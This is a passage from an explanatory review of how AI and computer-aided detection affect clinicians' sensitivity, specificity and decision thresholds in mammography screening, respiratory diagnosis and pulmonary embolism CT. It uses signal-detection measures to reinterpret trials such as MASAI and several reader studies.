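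The explanation produced the largest shift, whereas the Milan radiologists followed wrong advice less often when they had a heatmap. An explanation can help people check a recommendation, but it can also make the recommendation more persuasive. The puzzle experiment used one c for all answers, so we cannot tell whether people lowered their threshold only when the AI reported a theme. Each person also had only 20 puzzles, too few to measure an individual's threshold well.

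In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), telling people how accurate an AI system was seemed to make them worse at giving it the right weight. The researchers recruited 645 people online, without selecting for medical training, to search 200 mammograms with 12 cancers. Most had an aid that correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, and half of these participants were told the figure in advance. Those who knew it made more false alarms and had a lower d′ (p = 0.02) and a lower c (p = 0.005), but they missed about as many cancers as the others. False alarms increased with the two less accurate aids but not with the most accurate one.

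Kunar and colleagues suggest that learning the aid's accuracy led people to trust it too much. They also consider it possible that people who learned that the aid missed many cancers ignored it and returned to their usual threshold. A comparison with the 44 participants who had no aid points to the second explanation. When the aid marked 33% or 67% of cancers, people who did not know its accuracy were significantly more conservative than the unaided group. People who did know it did not differ significantly from that group.

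Participants also learned how often the aid marked a cancer but not that it marked a quarter of healthy images, so they could not have worked out how much a box should change the odds of cancer. The published c combines images with and without boxes, but the data are public, so researchers could check where the extra false alarms occurred. They should be mostly on images with boxes if people trusted the aid too much, and also on images without boxes if people ignored it.

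### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

An AI system could avoid misleading clinicians by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other saw only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest.

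The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect, so the system did not have to identify uncertain predictions itself. The table covers only the conditions selected for withholding. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the average error rates.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
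|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 69% | 60% | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| AI predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 59% | 45% | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 55% | 58% | 59% | 0.43 | 0.01 |

When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, the criterion c barely changed overall because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Among patients who had the condition, the AI usually gave a falsely low score, and the clinicians' threshold for treatment rose by about 0.27. Among patients who did not have it, the score was usually falsely high, and the threshold fell by about 0.38. Visual search is less likely to explain these shifts than those in mammography, because clinicians also had symptoms, test results and medical histories.

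Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Clinicians did not treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment when the AI deferred, about the same as when it showed them wrong predictions (41%) and significantly more than without AI (31%). Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have made the conditions they covered seem more likely causes of the patient's illness.

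The first explanation implies a higher threshold for treatment, but that alone does not fit the numbers. If clinicians had simply required more evidence, the shift that reduced sensitivity from 69% to 58% should have raised specificity from 60% to about 71%, but specificity was 59%. Perhaps clinicians thought less carefully about conditions the AI did not flag, which would resemble a radiologist's shorter search. The estimates of specificity are very imprecise, though, and clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue could also have lowered their performance on the later cases with AI.

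Experience with AI may help clinicians interpret its deferrals. The share of conditions wrongly left untreated rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians. A trial could test whether experience helps by giving some newcomers practice cases that show what happened to patients after the AI deferred.

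## Whether AI in clinical practice has raised sensitivity at the cost of specificity

The main worry about AI assistance in the clinic is that it makes clinicians more willing to call findings positive without making them any better at telling diseased patients from healthy ones. If so, any gain in sensitivity must come with lower specificity, and more healthy patients will be wrongly diagnosed.

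If AI lowers clinicians' decision criterion (c) without changing how well they tell diseased from healthy patients (d′), sensitivity rises and specificity falls. But specificity is Φ(d′/2 + c), so it stays the same if d′ rises by twice as much as c falls. For example, if an AI system lowers c by 0.15, a modest rise of 0.30 in d′ is enough to keep specificity unchanged.

The relevant d′ is that of the clinician and the AI together, so informative AI output can raise it if the clinician uses some of that output. The rise may still be too small to prevent a loss of specificity, as in the earlier example of a clinician who lowered the threshold only on flagged cases. The argument for a trade-off is strongest when flags carry almost no information, and for years many radiologists worked with software that came close to this.

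### Computer-aided detection before modern AI

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and its use grew quickly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, increased payments for it in 2002. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) report in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008. They estimate that even on the most optimistic view, in which CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, it would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each mark on a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise have missed.

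In an early experiment reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Of these, 31 came from women whose cancer was found only after a negative screen, and 89 came from healthy women. The software marked the right place in 16 of the 31 cancer cases, but it also marked 73 of the 89 healthy ones. With CAD, the share of cancers the radiologists identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. All 19 had a higher recall rate. These figures imply that their decision threshold (c) fell by 0.25, while their ability to distinguish cancers from healthy cases (d′) stayed at about 0.5.

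The first large study of CAD in practice seemed to show the same thing. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reports that a team led by Joshua Fenton found CAD made mammography less accurate by adding false positives. The 2007 study covered 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies became 20% more common. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not significant.

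These rates imply that c fell by 0.15 and d′ barely changed, but the estimate for d′ is imprecise. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance (P = 0.32), and the true d′ could have risen or fallen by more than 0.2. A comparison of all 43 facilities, adjusted for differences between their patients and radiologists, gave an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Discrimination may therefore have worsened, which would make the trade even less favourable than assumed in the argument.

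The loss of specificity was much smaller in a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity at the centres that adopted CAD fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, while sensitivity did not change. That is about five extra false recalls per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 30 at the seven facilities in the first study.

Lehman and colleagues found no liberal shift. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. Their ROC model, like the regressions described earlier, had separate terms for threshold and accuracy, and accuracy was significantly lower with CAD. They also compared readings by 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD. The table gives the published rates and the d′ and c calculated from them.

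| Evidence on CAD | Sensitivity, without and with | Specificity, without and with | d′, without and with | c, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 19 radiologists | 32.2%, 42.1% | 83.0%, 76.0% | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.71, 0.45 |
| Seven US facilities, before and after | 80.4%, 84.0% | 90.2%, 87.2% | 2.15, 2.13 | 0.22, 0.07 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3%, 85.3% | 91.4%, 91.6% | 2.51, 2.43 | 0.11, 0.16 |
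| Lehman and colleagues, same 107 radiologists | 89.6%, 83.3% | 89.6%, 90.7% | 2.52, 2.29 | 0.00, 0.18 |

In the last comparison, the radiologists were more conservative with CAD and discriminated less well, so they missed more cancers. This could happen if radiologists became used to dismissing marks and also assumed unmarked areas were safe, as readers may have done in the experiments on wrong prompts. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. However, they advise caution about the comparison because it was a subgroup analysis. The radiologists read with CAD at some sites and without it at others, and the sites may have differed in other ways.

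Even a strong link between computer-aided detection (CAD) marks and recalls does not prove that the marks caused them. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight UK readers examined past screening mammograms and noted any abnormalities, then looked at the CAD marks before making a decision.

| Women | Share with at least one mark | Recalled if marked | Recalled if unmarked |
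|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 64% | 7% | 2% |
| With cancer, in some cases diagnosed years later | 65% | 58% | 7% |

Marks were about equally common in women with and without cancer, so the presence of a mark was almost no evidence of cancer. Yet readers recalled healthy women more than four times as often when there was a mark. If the marks caused this difference, the readers were lowering their threshold without good reason. But the software marks features that look suspicious, and readers would probably have recalled more of these women anyway. The initial notes could settle this, since they would show which recalls the readers were considering before they saw any marks.

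A mark's position and size predicted recall better than its presence did. Readers recalled 82% of the women whose cancer was marked in the right place and 15% of the other women with cancer. Recall was also more likely with larger marks, which stood for higher scores. Among healthy women with marks only for calcifications (small calcium deposits), readers recalled five of the 11 with large marks and two of the 72 with small ones. This could mean that readers lowered their threshold for recall as the score rose, or that the software gave higher scores to calcifications they would have found suspicious anyway.

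*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports a randomised trial in England that tested CAD as a replacement for a second reader. The 31,057 women in the trial had their mammograms read by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or in both ways. AuntMinnie reports that one reader with CAD could perform about as well as two readers. This is useful for planning a screening programme, but the trial removed a reader as well as adding CAD, so it does not isolate CAD's effect on a reader's threshold.

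### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on modern AI has the same limitation. It comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its results on missed cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI sorted mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and also helped the radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

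Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). If each pair of rates came from a single reader, d′ would have risen from 2.81 to 3.03 and c would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.66. Specificity did not change because the rise in d′ is twice the fall in c. Across the whole programme, AI raised sensitivity without the predicted loss of specificity.

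The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because nobody knows how many cancers were present at screening. The trial counted cancers detected at screening and interval cancers, which appear after a negative screen and before the next one is due. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Combined with the sensitivities, these rates imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports a 29% increase in detection, which agrees with this estimate.

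AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 (about 82 women compared with 93), a difference well within chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

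### Why a programme's recall rate is not one reader's threshold

Many European double-reading programmes hold a consensus discussion before recalling a woman whom either radiologist has flagged. The recall rate therefore depends on both radiologists' thresholds, how often they flag the same women, and how strict the discussion is.

*Screening mammography* shows how much this can matter, using data from 54,808 women screened in the Capital Region of Denmark in 2012 and 2013. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

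| Decision | Cancers found, of 578 | Healthy women called positive, of 54,230 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 379 | 1,560 | 2.30 | 0.75 |
| Second reader | 356 | 1,291 | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| Consensus | 416 | 1,288 | 2.56 | 0.70 |

The consensus found more cancers than either reader position, with no more false positives than the stricter one. The second reader added cancers that the first had missed, and the discussion removed false positives. No reader had to lower a threshold to produce the consensus c of 0.70, even though it looks more lenient than either reader's.

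In MASAI, AI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so a shift in individual thresholds could have gone unnoticed. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the reading workload fell by 44%. If ordinary screening needs two readings per woman, the AI group averaged about 1.12, so roughly 88% of the women had only one reader.

Suppose each radiologist wrongly flags 2.5% of healthy women and their errors are independent. If every woman has two readers, 4.9% of healthy women go to a consensus discussion. If 88% of healthy women have one reader and the rest have two, only 2.8% do. To bring the figure back to 4.9%, each radiologist would have to flag about 4.4% of healthy women, a liberal shift of 0.25. If radiologists cleared the same proportion at consensus as before, the programme's specificity would not change, even though every reader had become more willing to flag.

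MASAI's equal specificities are consistent with individual readers having lowered their diagnostic thresholds considerably or not at all. To find out which, researchers would need each reader's decision from before any discussion, broken down by the AI's risk category.

Germany's PRAIM study also examined AI in a double-reading programme, and found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI without recalling more women. But radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the mammograms in the two groups may have differed more than they would in a randomised trial. Its recall rate, like MASAI's, reflects the decisions of more than one reader.

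### One reader at a time in the United States

With single reading, one radiologist usually decides whether to recall the patient, so the recall rate is a better guide to the radiologist's threshold. Single reading is normal in the United States, and some American specialists doubt that MASAI's results apply there. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), the breast radiologist Amy Patel calls for similar studies with single readers.

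In a study published in March 2026, Emily Ambinder and colleagues at Johns Hopkins compared 21,630 screening examinations from before the introduction of AI with 24,520 from afterwards, as Allegretto describes in *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. The software was a slightly later version of Transpara than the one used in MASAI. The recall rate was 12.3% before AI and 12.8% after it (p = 0.13), and radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women before and 7.0 after (p = 0.69).

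From these figures, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recall runs from a fall of about 0.1 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. If the two periods were otherwise comparable, any rise AI caused was much smaller than the three-point rise at the seven facilities that adopted CAD. For cancer detection, the interval runs from 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. The study also cannot measure sensitivity, because the published comparison does not count the cancers that screening missed.

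The recall rate changed little overall, but it differed greatly between the AI's risk categories:

| AI risk category | Share of examinations | Recall rate | Cancers found | Women recalled per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.3% | 8.5% | 8 | about 160 |
| Intermediate | 34.9% | 17.9% | 72 | about 21 |
| Elevated | 3.8% | 35.7% | 91 | about 4 |

Women in the low-risk category accounted for about 41% of recalls but less than 5% of the cancers. An ideal radiologist would require much stronger evidence from the image to recall these women than to recall those at elevated risk. The radiologists may have applied separate thresholds to some extent, but the table cannot show this, because they would have found the elevated-risk mammograms more suspicious even without AI. Running the software on the earlier examinations would allow a comparison by risk category. If AI led radiologists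 to use separate thresholds, the recall rate should have fallen among low-risk women and risen among those at elevated risk, perhaps with little change overall.

Such a change could improve specificity considerably, but it could also lead radiologists to miss cancers. The software missed 15 of the 171 cancers, either by rating the examination low-risk or by marking the wrong area, but radiologists found them. A radiologist who dismissed every low-risk examination would avoid about 1,270 false recalls and miss eight of these cancers.

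### Why reader studies may not predict practice

Reader studies of modern AI mostly contradict the claim that discrimination stays the same. In the 2025 experiment by Gommers and colleagues, half of the 150 mammograms came from women with cancer. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that average sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with AI, and specificity was 89.0% without AI and 91.1% with AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, according to HealthDay (2025). The average rates imply that discrimination (d′) rose by 0.35 and the decision threshold (c) fell by only 0.06.

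A larger experiment in Singapore gave similar results. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, asked 17 radiologists to read 500 mammograms without AI and then, after a month's break, with AI heatmaps and risk scores. The radiologists did not know that half of the women had cancer.

| Radiologists | Sensitivity, without and with AI | Specificity, without and with AI | d′, without and with AI | c, without and with AI |
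|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9%, 61.6% | 94.6%, 96.3% | 1.78, 2.08 | 0.72, 0.75 |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4%, 64.1% | 96.7%, 96.7% | 1.97, 2.20 | 0.85, 0.74 |
| 4 consultants | 68.5%, 70.5% | 96.0%, 97.0% | 2.23, 2.42 | 0.63, 0.67 |

Only the senior residents became more willing to call a case positive with AI. Because they also became better at distinguishing positive from negative cases, their specificity did not fall. The residents' gains in sensitivity were statistically significant, but the changes in AUC were not. Everyone read without AI first, so practice may also have contributed. An earlier meta-analysis of skin cancer diagnosis found the same general pattern, with both sensitivity and specificity higher when clinicians had AI.

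The most obvious difference between these experiments and screening is the proportion of women who have cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, whose work on rare targets was mentioned earlier, raised this problem in an editorial on the Gommers experiment. According to Hall's report, Wolfe puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4%, compared with 50% in the experiment.

Prevalence also changes how often a flag is correct. If an AI system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 90% of its flags would be correct in the experiment, but only about 3.5% would be correct in a screening population with a prevalence of 0.4%. Readers in the experiment would see an obvious cancer behind many of the flags, which might make them more willing to accept doubtful ones. In practice, they would dismiss most flags and might begin to dismiss correct ones too. The same software could therefore produce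 a much smaller liberal shift in the clinic than in an experiment.

Wolfe also considers using AI to remove half of the mammograms from the radiologists' list. Even if it removed no cancers, prevalence among the rest would only double, to 0.8%, and an ideal reader with a d′ of 2 should lower the threshold by about 0.35. Wolfe wonders whether readers would instead behave as if cancer had become far more common and recall too many healthy women. However, an experiment using the same software had shown no loss of specificity.

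But enriched sets do not always make readers lenient. Without AI, the Singapore radiologists were conservative, missing between 31% and 45% of the cancers on average and calling about 95% of the other women negative. In the earlier Swedish reader study, which also had 50% prevalence, radiologists without AI recalled a third of the healthy women. Researchers therefore cannot use one standard correction for enrichment to predict thresholds in practice.

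### Agreement with AI on lung scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* studies emergency and hospital care, where disease is much more common than in screening. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, signed by 389 radiologists in a US hospital system. Eight sites introduced an AI system between August 2019 and July 2022. When the system detected a possible clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert and a heatmap. Other scans kept their place in the queue and had a grey indicator.

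On average, radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no embolism and 84% of the time when it flagged one. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But a gap of this size could arise even if radiologists never looked at the AI output.

If 10% of patients have an embolism and the AI has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, it correctly flags 85 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 18. This means that 83% of its flags are right, as are 98% of its 897 negative results. A radiologist who ignored the AI and never made a mistake would therefore agree with 83% of the flags and 98% of the negative results. These are almost the observed rates, even though this radiologist has no preference for negative results and the AI has not moved the threshold.

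More generally, the rate of agreement with flags is

The share of AI flags that clinicians accept equals the share of flags that are right times the share of right flags they accept, plus the share of flags that are wrong times the share of wrong flags they accept.

Very different behaviour can produce the same total:

| Share of flags that are right | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Agreement with flags |
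|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 8% | 84% |
| 84% | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| 70% | 100% | 47% | 84% |

In the first row, radiologists reject many real embolisms, and in the last row they accept nearly half of the false alarms. These problems need opposite corrections, but a hospital cannot tell from the agreement rate which one it has. Measuring a shift in diagnostic threshold would also require readings of the same scans made without AI.

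The change over time is more suggestive. Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year of AI use and 12% by the second, while they still diagnosed embolism in only 2% to 3% of unflagged scans. If the flags were equally accurate in both years, radiologists must have become more willing to accept them. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. The paper also mentions institutional pressure to avoid missed diagnoses and liability, which could lower the action threshold on flagged scans.

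A lower threshold on flagged scans should also have increased the number of diagnoses. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting 88% of flags instead of 70% would add about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans, if nothing else changed. But the overall diagnosis rate was 10.11% before AI and 10.25% afterwards, and the monthly rates show no clear change. This counts against a large overall drop in the threshold but does not rule one out. Emergency departments supplied 56% of the scans before AI and 75% afterwards, and if a smaller share of the later patients had an embolism, a lower threshold could still have left the diagnosis rate steady. The before-and-after comparison also combines the first year with later ones, so separate diagnosis and flag rates for each year would be a better test.

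The averages hide large differences between radiologists. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over five years, but the radiologists who disagreed most in the fifth year still rejected about half of the flags. A radiologist who accepts every flag will eventually accept a false alarm, but many radiologists saw few flags and could have had a year without one.

Radiologists' agreement with the AI also didn't rise or fall steadily with how often they inspected its evidence. Those who moved the cursor over the AI's key image for about 8% of flags agreed with 81% of the flags, as did those who inspected about 45%. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who inspected about 26%. The paper suggests that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the alerts, while the most engaged were checking them closely and finding reasons to reject some.

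Later scans give some indication of whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but only for a small and unusual group. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI assistance, 1,375 had another within 30 days. In only about 26 of these patients had the radiologist rejected an AI flag on the first scan. Both the radiologist and the AI found an embolism on 31% of their later scans, and neither did on 65%. When the radiologist had diagnosed an embolism despite a negative AI result, both found none on 54% of the later scans. A later scan cannot prove who was right about the first, because the original clot may have dissolved with treatment and a clot found later may be new.

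The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI, and the partly random assignment of patients to radiologists, to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' diagnostic skill and the way they balance false positives against misses. This method resembles the one Chan and colleagues used for pneumonia, but it also requires that patients seen before and after the AI arrived be otherwise similar.
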